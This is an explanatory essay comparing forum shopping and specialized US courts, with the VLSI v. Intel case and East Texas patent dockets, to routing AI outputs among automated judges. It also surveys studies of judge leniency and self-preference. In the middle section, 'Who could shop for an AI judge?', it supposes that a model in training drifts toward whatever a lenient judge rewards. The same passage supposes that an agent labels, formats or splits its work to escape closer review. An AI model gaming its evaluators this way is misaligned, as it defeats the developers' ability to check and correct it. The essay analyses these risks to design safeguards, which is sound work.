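# What Forum Shopping and Specialized Courts Teach About Routing AI Outputs to Judges

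## How does a case reach a court, and an AI output reach a judge?

Forum shopping is choosing a court for a case because that court is likely to favor the chooser. It is possible when the law allows a case to go ahead in more than one place and the judges in those places differ. Litigants have long done it, and American judges, legislators and legal scholars have studied it, defended it and tried to stop it. Their work also covers related questions, such as why some courts compete for cases and whether a court that hears only one kind of case decides those cases better.

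Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar problem. Human evaluation of AI outputs is slow and costly, so developers leave much of it to automated evaluators, called judges. These judges differ in what they accept, so whoever or whatever assigns outputs to judges has some control over the result. Lessons from the courts apply only as far as the two procedures are alike, and they are more alike at some steps than at others.

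### A lawsuit from filing to appeal

In April 2019 VLSI Technology, which owns patents but does not make products from them, sued the chipmaker Intel for patent infringement. The suit passed through nearly every point at which someone can influence where a case goes.

The Congressional Research Service's *Where a Suit Can Proceed* (2024) describes two sets of rules that limit where a plaintiff may sue, jurisdiction and venue. Jurisdiction is a court's power to rule on a case. A court needs jurisdiction over both the parties and the subject of the dispute, and the parties can waive only the first requirement. Venue rules determine which of the courts with jurisdiction is the proper place for the suit. State courts can hear most kinds of dispute, while federal courts can hear only those that the Constitution and a federal statute authorize. Many cases qualify for both systems, so a plaintiff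 often begins by choosing between state and federal court. VLSI did not have that choice because patent infringement claims belong in federal court.

The federal trial courts, called district courts, cover 94 districts, according to U.S. Courts' *About U.S. District Courts*. The general venue provision in the U.S. Code's *Title 28—Judiciary and Judicial Procedure* lets a plaintiff file in a district where any defendant resides, if all the defendants reside in that district's state, or where a substantial part of the events took place. For venue purposes, a defendant corporation resides in any district whose court has personal jurisdiction over it, which widens the choice considerably. Someone suing the federal government can usually also file in their home district. Patent suits follow their own venue statute, which the Supreme Court construed narrowly in 2017, but the Congressional Research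 Service still describes forum shopping as common in patent cases.

VLSI chose the Waco Division of the Western District of Texas. Some districts have geographic divisions, which can be very small. Waco had one permanent district judge, Alan Albright, according to Law360's *Fed. Circ. Faults Albright For Moving Intel Trial To Waco* (2020).

Filing in a district does not normally determine which judge hears a case. Federal law lets each court with more than one judge divide the work by its own rules and orders. *Guidance for Civil Case Assignment in District Courts* (2024), issued by the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, describes this as wide latitude. For example, *Assignment of Cases*, a local rule of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia, requires the clerk to assign each case as the chief judge directs or by a random electronic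 method, and to keep a record of every assignment. The clerk may not reveal the assignment sequence to anyone unless a district judge orders it.

Clerks once assigned cases to judges by drawing index cards, according to *Random Assignment of Federal Judges Is Important to Retain Public Confidence* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee. Each judge's name appeared several times in a shuffled deck, and the clerk pulled the top card for each new case. Software now does the same job. The random draw is meant to keep lawyers from picking their judge and judges from picking their cases.

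When a division has only one judge, random assignment within it always picks that judge. The federal judiciary acknowledged in U.S. Courts' *Conference Acts to Promote Random Case Assignment* (2024) that local rules assigning cases within a division had let litigants pre-select a judge by filing in a single-judge division. According to The Federal Lawyer's *Forum Shoppers Beware* (2024), a plaintiff who files in Amarillo, a single-judge division in the Northern District of Texas, is nearly certain to get its one judge (the chief judge can move cases). The chance would be 6.25 percent if the clerk drew from all sixteen judges in the district.

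Judge shopping is forum shopping aimed at one particular judge. A plaintiff who picks a district for its precedents or its juries is still randomly assigned one of the judges who sit there. Filing in a single-judge division removes that randomness. William Baker, writing in The Federal Lawyer, thinks the difference is one of principle, since courts have traditionally deferred to the plaintiff's choice of forum but not to the choice of a judge. Some commentators whom the Congressional Research Service cites are less sure that anyone can draw a firm line between accepted strategy and abuse. Both positions are tenable, but for anyone designing an assignment system, the practical point is that the choice of where to file determines more of the outcome when fewer judges could be assigned.

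The defendant can also influence which court hears the case. A defendant sued in state court can often remove the case to federal court, and one who objects to the location can ask for a transfer. The U.S. Code allows a district court to transfer a case to another district or division where the plaintiff might have brought it, for the convenience of parties and witnesses and in the interest of justice. Some defendants act long before any dispute. *Executive Branch Forum Shopping* points to companies that write a choice of court into their customer contracts, or that move their place of incorporation to channel litigation toward a particular court.

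Intel asked Albright to send the case to Delaware, and he refused. In October 2019 he agreed to move it to Austin, another division of the same district, but kept it on his own docket, according to *Intel Files Petition for Writ of Mandamus* by the Waco law firm Naman Howell. A transfer protects a defendant against judge shopping only if it also changes the judge.

Then the pandemic closed the Austin courthouse to jury trials while Waco stayed open. In November 2020 Albright ordered the trial back to Waco. Intel asked the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit for a writ of mandamus, an order from a higher court that corrects a lower one while the case is still running. The Federal Circuit granted it in December because Albright had no authority to move the trial without the rest of the case unless Intel consented. VLSI then asked him to move the whole case, and he did so on December 31.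 Intel petitioned again and lost. The Federal Circuit wrote in *In Re Intel Corporation* (2021) that it might have weighed the factors differently, but that it could not call the decision a clear abuse of discretion, which Intel had to show to overturn the routing decision.

The jury found that Intel had infringed two patents and awarded $1.5 billion for one and $675 million for the other. Albright denied a new trial and Intel appealed. In December 2023, the Federal Circuit reversed the finding of infringement on one patent, vacated the damages on the other, and sent the damages question back to the trial court (Thacker, 2024, *VLSI Tech. LLC v. Intel Corp*). A second jury found in May 2025 that the investment firm Fortress controls VLSI. Law360's *Albright Left Key Issue In Billion-Dollar IP Fight Unanswered* reports that Albright left the bench in August 2026 without deciding whether that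 finding lets Intel avoid the verdicts.

Appeals usually go to the court of appeals for the region. Three judges hear them, without witnesses or a jury, and decide whether the trial court applied the law correctly, as the Sixth Circuit's *Structure of the Federal Judiciary* describes. Intel's appeal concerned patents, so it went to the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals from the whole country and appeals on certain other subjects. That makes it a specialized court, meaning one that hears only certain kinds of case, or all cases of a kind. The Justice Department lists other specialized courts at the trial level, including the Tax Court and the Court of International Trade. District courts are general courts and hear nearly every category of federal case. Since 1995, the Judicial Conference has wanted district judges to remain generalists. Its policy covers how courts assign cases,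 but plaintiffs can work against it by choosing where to file. When they repeatedly bring one kind of case to one small division, its judge becomes a specialist in practice, although no legislature has created a specialized court.

### An AI output from router to verdict

Suppose a user asks a language model for database code, and the model returns the code with a paragraph of explanation. The developer wants this output evaluated before anyone relies on it. In a system with several AI judges, a router decides which one evaluates it. The router may be a trained model or a fixed rule, such as sending all code to the code judge. It bases its choice on information about the output, called the route key. This may be a label, the topic of the prompt, the length of the answer, or the text itself.

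Many systems have no router. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) describes single-judge setups as common in public leaderboards and companies' internal evaluations. In these setups, choosing the judge is a single routing decision that covers every output.

The judge that receives the output may be any of several kinds of program:

- A **prompted language-model judge** is a general-purpose language model with written instructions to evaluate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives three usual formats: the judge scores one answer, say from 1 to 10, picks the better of two, or rates an answer against a reference answer.
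- A **reward model** is a model that developers train, typically on people's choices between pairs of answers, to give any new answer a number. Its main use is in training other models.
- A **classifier** sorts outputs into fixed categories, such as allowed and disallowed. It usually produces a probability, and the developer sets the threshold at which the output fails.
- A **verifier** checks an output against something that can settle whether it is right. It may run code against tests, compare a number with the known answer, or pass a proof through a proof checker. Some developers also use the word for a trained model that estimates correctness, which is a weaker thing.

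*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes the basic case for a language-model judge as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the thing under evaluation, C is its context (a scoring guide, a reference answer, part of a log), and ŷ is the verdict. If the decisive fact lies outside x and C, the judge has no way to get it. For example, database code can look correct on the page but fail when it runs. The survey therefore distinguishes a newer kind of evaluator, the agentic judge, which can carry out checks such as running the code, opening the files or looking up a source, and use the results in its verdict.

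A developer can also put one output before a panel. *Vibe Coding on Trial* describes a system in which several language models judge answers to tasks in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The system accepts an answer only if every judge agrees. This unanimity rule is suitable when accepting a bad output does more harm than rejecting a good one.

According to You and colleagues, developers use verdicts to compare models, to filter machine-made training data and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's parameters to favor outputs that score well. A verdict can also determine whether an output goes to the user. Using a verdict as a reward has no good parallel in court, because a judgment resolves a dispute and may guide later litigants, whereas a reward directly changes the system that will produce the next output.

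### Expert orchestration

*Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) makes the most explicit argument for specialized judges. It objects to the habit of sending every question to one large general model and proposes "expert orchestration" instead. One judge would specialize in factual accuracy, another in legality, and others in ethics or in detecting invented claims. Each would rate many models on its own dimension. A router would then use those ratings, along with the user's preferences, price and speed, to pick a model for each query.

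Unlike the router in the database example, this one sends queries to models, and judges mostly contribute earlier, through ratings that inform the router's choices. But the proposal also covers designs in which judges evaluate finished answers. In one, several models answer and the judge picks which answer the user receives. In another, a cascade, the system calls one model at a time and returns the first answer that scores above a threshold. Quirke and colleagues cite experiments in which cascades beat single models at several levels of cost, and they note that such a router's quality depends heavily on that of its judge.

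One weakness of the cascade is that it keeps submitting answers until one passes, much as a litigant might try one court after another. Suppose a judge passes 5 percent of bad answers and three models in a row produce bad ones. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that one of the three gets through is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent.

*Beyond Monoliths*, a position paper, supports specialized judges mainly with arguments from other fields. It relies on Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem, which states that a majority vote becomes more reliable as a group grows if each member is right more often than not and their errors are independent. Independence is a demanding condition for language models that may share training data, and the theorem gives no evidence that they meet it. The paper also calls the judges' independence and objectivity their key attribute, but lists how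 to combine several judges as an open research question.

Users can also say which judges matter to them, which is an advantage. Someone who needs a legally sound answer can put the legality judge first. This would look like judge shopping in a courtroom, but it seems harmless here because the user gains from a correct answer and has no stake in a lenient verdict. A company with the same control over the evaluation of its own model could gain from a lenient verdict.

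### Matching the roles

| Role | Federal lawsuit | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Party | Plaintiff and defendant | Developer, or the model or agent that produced the output; usually no opponent |
| Case | The complaint and the dispute behind it | One output, with its prompt and context |
| Filing rule | Jurisdiction, venue and the local assignment rule | The router and its route key |
| Judge | District judge, often with a jury | Language-model judge, reward model, classifier or verifier |
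| Appeal | Panel of three judges reviews for legal error | Escalation to a stronger or costlier judge, if the developer provides for it |

These pairings are inferences from how the two systems work, and nobody has tested them as a set. The filing rule is probably the best match. Federal courts have something close to a route key in the civil cover sheet, a form filed with a new complaint that includes a code for the nature of the suit. The Judicial Conference suggests that courts could use such codes to decide which cases go into a district-wide draw. The plaintiff's side fills in the form, so a route key can come from an interested party.

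The analogy is weaker for the parties. Intel had lawyers, a right to object to Waco and billions of dollars at stake. An AI output normally has no defendant, so nobody asks for a transfer when the router picks a convenient judge. Appeals differ for the same reason. In court the loser files the appeal, while an AI system escalates an output when a rule triggers it, for instance when the first judge's confidence is low. If that judge confidently accepted a bad output, such a rule would not trigger further review.

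### Who could shop for an AI judge?

The developer is the obvious candidate, because anyone who builds an evaluation picks the judge model, writes its instructions and fixes its settings. *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (2025) searches 4,480 judge configurations, with 80 ways of prompting alone, to find a better judge at a lower price. That aim is legitimate and useful, but a developer could run the same kind of search for the configuration that favors its own model. Known biases would help, since the paper notes that language-model judges can favor longer answers or answers that they wrote themselves. Plaintiffs such as VLSI also have to choose a court before the verdict, whereas a developer can collect verdicts from many judges and then decide which one to publish.

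A model in training may gain the same benefit without choosing anything. Suppose a router sends answers containing code to a strict verifier and plain prose to a lenient language-model judge. Bad answers in prose then earn reward more often than bad answers in code. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behavior more frequent, so the model should drift toward prose wherever the task permits it, even if it has no information about either judge. This example is an inference from how such training works, and the size of the effect would depend on how much more lenient one judge is and how easily the model can change the feature the router uses.

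Within a single job, an AI agent (a system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps) could influence which judge sees its output. It might label its own work, choose the file format, or split a large change into pieces that each fall below the threshold for closer review. Any of these could change the routing even if the agent did it for ordinary reasons.

Of the three, only the developer chooses a judge as a litigant chooses a court, by comparing the options in advance and picking the one that serves its interests. Training pushes a model toward whatever a judge has already rewarded. An agent influences the route from inside a task, usually without a list of judges to compare, although an agent that could read the routing rule and reason about it would be closer to a litigant. These differences affect which safeguards work. Requiring a developer to disclose which judges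 it tried, or banning it from switching judges after the results are in, can restrain it because it answers to customers, regulators and its own staff. Neither measure changes what a training run rewards or which parts of the route key an agent can edit. To address those, the developer has to change the router, the reward or the agent's permissions.

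## What does a party gain by choosing its judge?

Suppose three judges would accept 30, 50 and 70 percent of the same set of cases. A party assigned one of them at random has a 50 percent chance of acceptance. If the party can choose, it will take the judge who accepts 70 percent, which raises its chance by 20 percentage points.

A party allowed to try all three judges in turn, stopping at the first acceptance, can do even better. If the verdicts are independent, all three judges reject with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 10.5 percent, so the chance that at least one accepts is 89.5 percent. If the judges instead apply the same standard and differ only in strictness, the most lenient one accepts everything the other two would, so the chance stays at 70 percent.

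Courts mostly block this second strategy. A plaintiff who loses on the merits usually cannot bring the same claim against the same defendant in another court. Challenges to government policy have been a partial exception, because different plaintiffs can challenge the same policy in different courts. Gugliuzza and Anderson note in *Why Do Judges Compete for Cases?* that plaintiffs in politically charged cases prefer judges willing to issue a nationwide injunction, an order that stops a policy everywhere. A refusal bound only the plaintiffs who had asked for the injunction, so the government had to win every case to keep its policy in force. The Supreme Court sharply limited such injunctions in *Trump v. CASA* (2025).

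A developer evaluating an AI can keep trying judges unless it adopts a rule against doing so. A party that could predict each judge's verdict on its case would reach the same 89.5 percent with a single filing. Running every judge before choosing one therefore gives a developer the benefit of foresight that litigants do not have.

### More judges, or judges further apart?

The gain from choosing depends on how many judges are available and how much they differ. Suppose their acceptance rates follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The most lenient of n judges then has an expected acceptance rate σ × c(n) above the average, where c(n) is the expected largest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution.

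| Judges to choose from | c(n) | Gain if σ is 5 points | Gain if σ is 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 4.2 | 8.5 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.8 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 | 15.4 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 9.3 | 18.7 |

Doubling the spread among judges doubles what a party gains by choosing one, while increasing the number of judges from ten to twenty adds only about a fifth. Whoever runs an assignment system can therefore do more against shopping by narrowing that spread than by trimming a long list of judges, although cutting the list to one removes the choice.

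The table assumes that the chooser knows which judge is most lenient. A lawyer has to infer that from past rulings. If the lawyer's estimates of the judges' acceptance rates correlate with the true rates at r, the expected gain shrinks to r × σ × c(n), so a correlation of 0.5 gives half the gain of perfect knowledge. AI developers are much better placed because they can measure a judge's acceptance rate on the same outputs they want it to accept, with little effort and before anyone else is involved.

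They also have longer lists. If the 4,480 configurations in the 2025 search for a cheaper judge were all independent, c(n) would be about 3.6, so even a spread of 5 points would give a gain of 18 points. The real figure would be lower because many configurations use the same model with different instructions or settings, which makes their verdicts similar.

### Plaintiffs who lost their chosen court

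A defendant can sometimes get a case moved away from the court the plaintiff chose. In *Exorcising the Evil of Forum-Shopping* (1995), Kevin Clermont and Theodore Eisenberg used these transfers to estimate how much choosing the court helps plaintiffs. They compared federal civil cases that stayed where the plaintiff filed them with those that a judge had transferred. Plaintiffs won 58 percent of the cases that stayed and 29 percent of those transferred, and the drop appeared across quite different kinds of case. Clermont and Eisenberg attribute much of it to the loss of a favorable forum, and they defend transfer as a way to take back an advantage the plaintiff should not have had.

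One weakness of the design is that judges do not transfer cases at random. They are more likely to transfer a case with little connection to the court where the plaintiff filed it, and such a case may also be weak. The move itself can also hurt the plaintiff, for example by forcing them to hire new lawyers far from home. The 29 points therefore combine the effect of the new court with the effects of the move and of whatever led to it.

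In *Understanding the Realities of Modern Patent Litigation* (2014), John Allison, Mark Lemley and David Schwartz studied patent suits filed in 2008 and 2009. Of the suits that courts decided, patent owners won 45 percent in the Eastern District of Texas and 26 percent overall. The overall figure includes the Texas cases, so the gap between that district and the rest of the country was somewhat wider than 19 points. Gugliuzza and Anderson, who cite these figures, treat them as some evidence that patent owners do better in the Texas district, but add that a win is far from guaranteed.

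Neither comparison shows how the same case would have fared in the other court. To learn that, a researcher would need to know how the cases reached each court, because parties choose both where to sue and whether to continue the case.

### Cases that never reach a verdict

George Priest and Benjamin Klein set out the difficulty in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). Their model starts from the decision to settle. Say the plaintiff puts the chance of winning at p₁ and the defendant puts the plaintiff's chance at p₂. J is the amount at stake, C is the two sides' combined cost of going to trial, and S is their combined cost of settling. They go to trial only if

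(p₁ − p₂) × J > C − S.

If the stake is $1 million and a trial costs the two sides $300,000 more than a settlement, they go to trial only when the plaintiff's estimate of the chance that the plaintiff will win is more than 30 percentage points above the defendant's. That rarely happens in a clear case, because both sides put the chance near zero or near one. Large disagreements arise when the case is close to the line between winning and losing. The cases that reach a verdict are therefore an unusual sample, concentrated near that line, wherever the court draws it.

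Suppose one court rules for the plaintiff whenever the evidence scores above 40 for strength, and another requires 60. A claim that scores 50 is fairly sure to win in the lenient court, so the defendant there will pay a lot to settle it. In the strict court, the same claim settles for very little, or the plaintiff never brings it. The cases that go to trial cluster around 40 in the lenient court and around 60 in the strict one, and plaintiffs win about half of them in both. The win rate approaches one half as both sides' estimates become more accurate, provided they have equal amounts at stake. The choice of court is therefore worth a great deal to the plaintiff with a score of 50, even though the win rates are the same.

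Patent owners' choice of court can bias the raw gap in either direction. If owners of strong patents prefer East Texas, perhaps because they want a quick trial, they will win more often there even if the judge is no more lenient than any other. If owners of weak patents go there instead, hoping that the pressure of litigation will force a settlement, the raw gap would understate how much the court helps them. The gap between 45 and 26 percent is compatible with either explanation.

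Win rates also describe only a small part of the docket. Gugliuzza and Anderson cite research showing that more than 80 percent of patent infringement cases in 2010 and 2012 settled. In their view, patent owners choose a court mainly for procedures that give them leverage in settlement negotiations, and less for the prospect of a favorable verdict. If so, much of the gain from forum shopping would appear in confidential payments rather than in any court's win rate.

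The evidence doesn't fully fit the Priest and Klein model either. In its pure form, the model predicts that parties whose case moves to a less friendly court will lower their expectations and settle more of the weak claims, which brings the win rate back toward one half. The 29 percent win rate after transfer suggests that the parties do not adjust fully, that the two sides have unequal stakes, or that the transferred cases are different from the start. Patent owners' overall win rate of 26 percent is also well below one half. Still, the mechanism is sound enough that a court's win rate is not a reliable measure of its leniency.

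Researchers who study AI judges can avoid the problem by giving every judge the same outputs. No court system can do this with its cases, but outputs are easy to copy and, unlike lawsuits, do not settle before judgment. The problem returns once a system with a router is running. If a code verifier passes 40 percent of what it receives and a prose judge passes 80 percent, researchers cannot tell from the logs alone whether the prose judge is lenient or the router is sending it easier work.

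### The defense of forum shopping

Henry Friendly, a federal appeals judge, wrote in 1974 of the "evil of forum shopping". Another judge, J. Skelly Wright, called it the legal profession's national pastime. The legal scholar Friedrich Juenger argued that a lawyer's failure to pick an advantageous court may amount to malpractice. Gugliuzza and Anderson quote all three and consider forum shopping essential to a litigator's work.

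Pamela Bookman defends forum shopping in *The Unsung Virtues of Global Forum Shopping* (2016), mostly for disputes that cross national borders. She first argues that it gives people access to a court. Someone with a good claim may have no usable court at home, because the courts there are slow or do not recognize the claim, so the right to sue elsewhere may decide whether any judge hears the case. That right also helps private plaintiffs enforce rules that a government has not enforced. Her second argument is that courts and legislatures notice where cases go. Places that lose litigants have a reason to improve their procedures, and they can copy the places that attract them.

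The access argument is consistent with the arithmetic at the start of this section, because an acceptance rate does not show which judge is right. If 70 percent of the cases deserve to succeed, the judge who accepts 70 percent may be the accurate one, and a random draw would often send good claims to a judge who wrongly rejects them. Forum shopping corrects errors in that situation, but it creates them if only 30 percent of the cases deserve to succeed. The share of deserving cases varies by country and kind of case, so a general verdict on forum shopping is hard to defend.

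The competition argument looks weaker to me than the access argument when only one side does the choosing.

 

Courts that want cases have to please plaintiffs, and a defendant who dislikes the result cannot take the case elsewhere. Competition for cases can make procedure faster and cheaper, which helps everyone, or it can change procedure in ways that help only plaintiffs.

Both arguments apply partly to AI. A developer whose judge rejects correct answers has a good reason to look for a more lenient one. When developers compare judges, the market should also reward people who build accurate ones, provided the developers want accuracy rather than high scores.

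### How much the choice of AI judge matters

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested ten reasoning models as judges in October 2026. In the first part, the models rated about 500 sentences for sentiment and about 500 others for toxicity. The researchers combined each model with four rating scales and three levels of detail in the instructions, making 120 judge designs per task. They compared the ratings with those of 10 to 15 people per sentence.

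Most designs came close to the human ratings. On a scale from 1 to 7, a design's average rating differed from the human average by 0.11 points, and only 7 percent of designs were off by more than 0.3. But two toxicity designs at the extremes differed by 1.08 points on average, or 18 percent of the scale. Changing only the rating scale moved one judge's ratings by 0.93 points, mostly because judges rated toxicity too high on a scale from −3 to 3. A developer who blocks everything above a fixed toxicity score could let through much more text by switching between such designs.

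No model was best in every set-up. GLM-5.3 ranked first of ten in four of the toxicity set-ups and ninth in two others. A developer could therefore defend any of several judges as the best by citing a different set-up for each.

In the second part, the judges decided whether answers were right or wrong. The 600 questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers. Each judge received the verified correct answer, so it mainly had to decide whether the two matched. The 60 designs averaged 96.5 percent accuracy, and the least accurate scored 92.7 percent.

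In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, switching models changed leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points, from 41.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 97.2 percent for Gemini 3.7 Flash. They define leniency unusually, as the share of a judge's errors that are wrong acceptances. A judge with very few errors could score 100 percent while accepting hardly more answers than other judges, so the gap does not mean that one model accepted 56 percent more of the answers.

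The published error counts allow a calculation of what a party would have gained. Each model gave 3,600 verdicts. Gemini 3.7 Flash wrongly accepted about 208 answers and wrongly rejected 6, while GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly accepted 65 and wrongly rejected 93. Gemini therefore accepted about 6 percentage points more of the same answers. The gap was very uneven:

| Answers | Number | Gemini 3.7 Flash's acceptance rate, compared with GPT-5.6 Terra's | Compared with the average of all ten models |
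|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 designs agreed | 429 | the same | the same |
| At least 90 percent agreed | 124 | 11 points higher | 5 points higher |
| Fewer than 90 percent agreed | 47 | 52 points higher | 42 points higher |
| All answers | 600 | 6 points higher | 4 points higher |

The last column gives the gain over a random draw from the ten models, which is 4 points for a party with a typical answer and 42 points for a party whose answer is open to dispute. Part of the larger gain comes from how the 47 disputed answers are defined, as those on which these judges split. But forum shopping in court also helps mainly in disputed cases, because a plaintiff with a hopeless or an unbeatable claim has little reason to care which judge hears it.

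The instructions also affected how lenient the judges were. Wrong acceptances made up 81.3 percent of the judges' errors with minimal instructions and 52.4 percent with long, detailed ones, and the share fell for nine of the ten models. With the longer instructions, wrong acceptances fell from about 330 to 249 in 12,000 verdicts, but wrong rejections rose from 76 to about 226, so total errors went up. A developer who replaced the long instructions with the minimal ones would have gained both leniency and accuracy, as Bookman's defense would lead one to hope. Switching to Gemini 3.7 Flash would have gained leniency but reduced accuracy, because it was the least accurate of the ten models.

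Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the majority verdict as the truth where at least 90 percent of the designs agreed, which makes the judges look more accurate than they are. The gaps in acceptance do not depend on those labels. The judges were also given the correct answer. Judges without one can disagree more, so the gaps in acceptance are probably wider in ordinary use.

### Judges that favor their own answers

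Gemini 3.7 Flash was judging answers from another Google model, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that this may explain its leniency. Arena, a company that has examined this question directly, runs a website where visitors enter a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In *Self-Preference of AI Judges*, published on September 30, Arena (2026) reports that language-model judges prefer their own responses 70 percent more often than humans do. If that figure is a ratio, a model that wins 40 percent of its human votes would win 68 percent when it judges itself.

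*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) reports that the Arena team had twelve models judge 1,460 English-language comparisons from 2026 and compared their verdicts with the human votes. Most of the judges favored their own answers and those of models from the same family. The judges also agreed with one another far more often than with the voters. When all twelve picked the same answer, the voter had picked it only 60.6 percent of the time.

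In the opening example, the judge who accepts 70 percent is the best choice for every party. But a judge that favors its own family may have an average acceptance rate overall and still be the best choice for one developer. Checking only overall rates would miss this, so the evaluator has to break them down by who produced the output, as a court might compare a judge's rulings for local companies with the same judge's rulings for outsiders.

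A developer looking for a favorable judge may do better with a competitor's model than with its own. Han and Kim, who also found that changing the judge could reorder a ranking of nine systems, measured how far five judges departed from human voters in scoring each company's models. Three of the five favored their own company's models. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scored Anthropic's models lower than the voters did. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna showed no clear preference for OpenAI's models but scored Anthropic's 24.5 points higher than the voters did, on a scale where a win counts 100 and a tie 50. That made it the most favorable of the five judges for Anthropic. Luna ran with its reasoning switched off, which may have affected its verdicts, but a developer who tried all five judges would have found the advantage without having to know its cause.

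Some self-preference may be deserved. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, point out that stronger models often prefer their own answers more, and that those answers may be better. Earlier studies could not easily separate bias from better quality because they relied on subjective tasks. Arena's comparison with human votes helps, since voters should also reward better answers, but each comparison has only one person's vote, and that person may like a confident style or miss a factual error that the judge catches. The 70 percent is best read as a gap between judges and voters, and an unknown part of that gap is bias.

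Favoritism can also extend to models that a judge helped to train. Developers often train a "student" model on text written by a stronger model. *Preference Leakage* (Li et al., 2026) found that judges favor students trained on their text, and that this bias is harder to detect than previously known ones. An outsider can see when one Google model is judging another, but the source of a student's training data is often not public. Google's guidance on auditing AI judges now warns that they may score responses from related models more highly, as Lagonsin (2026) reported in late October in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*.

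### Do developers actually shop?

All of these studies show that a developer could gain by choosing its judge. In each one, researchers changed the judge and recorded what happened. The researchers did not observe a developer trying several judges and publishing the most favorable result, so the studies don't show that developers do this.

The evidence that parties choose their judges is much stronger for plaintiffs than for AI developers, because court filings are public. In 2021, according to Gugliuzza and Anderson, plaintiffs brought almost a quarter of the country's patent cases in the Western District of Texas, nearly all of them before Alan Albright in Waco. Chance or geography could not produce that concentration. AI evaluation leaves no comparable public record, and a developer that runs ten judges and reports one has no duty to disclose the other nine.

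The closest documented behavior is choosing which version of a model to release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reports that some companies privately tested many versions on Arena's site before making that choice. Meta tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models. The best of many noisy scores is higher than a typical one, whether a developer is choosing among versions or among judges. Arena disputed how much this matters, saying that 50 tests add about 11 points on its rating scale and that the gain fades as new votes arrive. An 11-point advantage means winning 51.6 percent of comparisons against an otherwise equal opponent. The episode shows that developers will run many private evaluations when the rules permit it, but not whether they do so with judges.

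A developer can also end up with a favorable judge without shopping for one. Using its own model as the judge may be cheapest and most convenient, and it keeps unreleased outputs inside the company. If nobody compares the judge's ratings with human ratings, the advantage goes unnoticed. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of language-generation research in which fewer than 8 percent of the studies that used a language-model judge explicitly checked it against human judgment.

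Outsiders could look for judge shopping by rerunning published outputs through other judges the developer might reasonably have used. If developers chose among ten equally plausible judges without regard to the results, the published judge should be the most favorable one about a tenth of the time. A much higher rate across many publications would point to shopping, or to a widespread habit of using judges from the same family as the model being judged. To distinguish the two, an investigator would need the developers' records of which judges they ran and when.

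## Why do some courts compete for cases?

Judges deliberately created some of the differences between courts that make forum shopping worthwhile. In *Forum Selling*, Klerman and Reilly (2016) describe judges who shaped their procedures to attract more cases. This practice, which they call forum selling, usually means favoring the party that chooses where to file.

Competing for cases is odd for a federal district judge, who has the job for life and earns the same salary however many cases arrive. Most judges don't compete, but the few who do have at times handled a large share of the country's patent litigation.

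### A few judges, many cases

Forum selling starts with a rule that lets plaintiffs sue almost anywhere. A judge who wants more patent cases has to appeal to the plaintiffs and lawyers who choose where to file. When they notice that a judge sets a fast schedule or is reluctant to transfer cases, they start filing in that court. They continue only while these favorable practices stay predictable, so the judge has a reason to maintain them.

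Even a few judges doing this can have large effects. Suppose plaintiffs would win 30 percent of cases in 93 of the 94 federal districts and 50 percent in the other one. The average across districts is 30.2 percent, so a survey of courts would show almost nothing unusual. But if 44 percent of all cases go to that one district, plaintiffs win 38.8 percent of cases overall.

Competition works differently when both sides choose the court. Two companies signing a contract can name the court that will hear any dispute between them, and a fair, efficient court makes the contract worth more to both. New York has attracted such contracts with a commercial division of expert judges. Klerman and Reilly think this kind of competition may well be beneficial, but they object to competition for cases in which one side chooses the court alone.

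Judges who want patent cases cannot attract them by offering friendlier patent law, because the Federal Circuit's patent rulings bind every district court. Congress created the Federal Circuit in 1982 partly to stop litigants from shopping among regional appeals courts. Anderson (2015) argues in *Court Competition for Patent Cases* that uniform law made differences in procedure matter more, so litigants shifted to shopping among trial courts.

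### Marshall and Waco

Marshall, Texas, has about 23,000 people and no large technology industry. T. John Ward became the federal district judge there in 1999 and, by his own account, sought out patent cases. He borrowed procedural rules from a California district and shortened the deadlines. Patent filings in the Eastern District of Texas, which includes Marshall, rose from 32 in 2002 to more than 200 in 2006, according to Gugliuzza and Anderson.

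The district had 13 percent of the country's patent suits in 2007, 28 percent in 2014 and 44 percent in the first half of 2015. Part of the increase came from a rule change that split large cases into many smaller ones. Patent owners in East Texas had often sued many unrelated companies in one case, so in 2010 the district had 10 percent of the suits but 25 percent of the defendants. Congress banned this practice in 2011, and patent owners then filed a separate suit against each company. In all of 2015, the district received more than 2,500 patent suits, nearly half the national total. Most went to one judge in Marshall, Rodney Gilstrap, who had taken over when Ward retired.

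Patent owners could choose their judge because the district's electronic filing system let them select a division, and a public order stated each judge's share of each division's cases. Under the 2009 order, Ward received all the patent cases filed in Marshall but only 90 percent of the other civil cases there. Klerman and Reilly point out that this arrangement also suited the district's other judges, who could agree to rules that attracted patent suits without having to hear those suits themselves.

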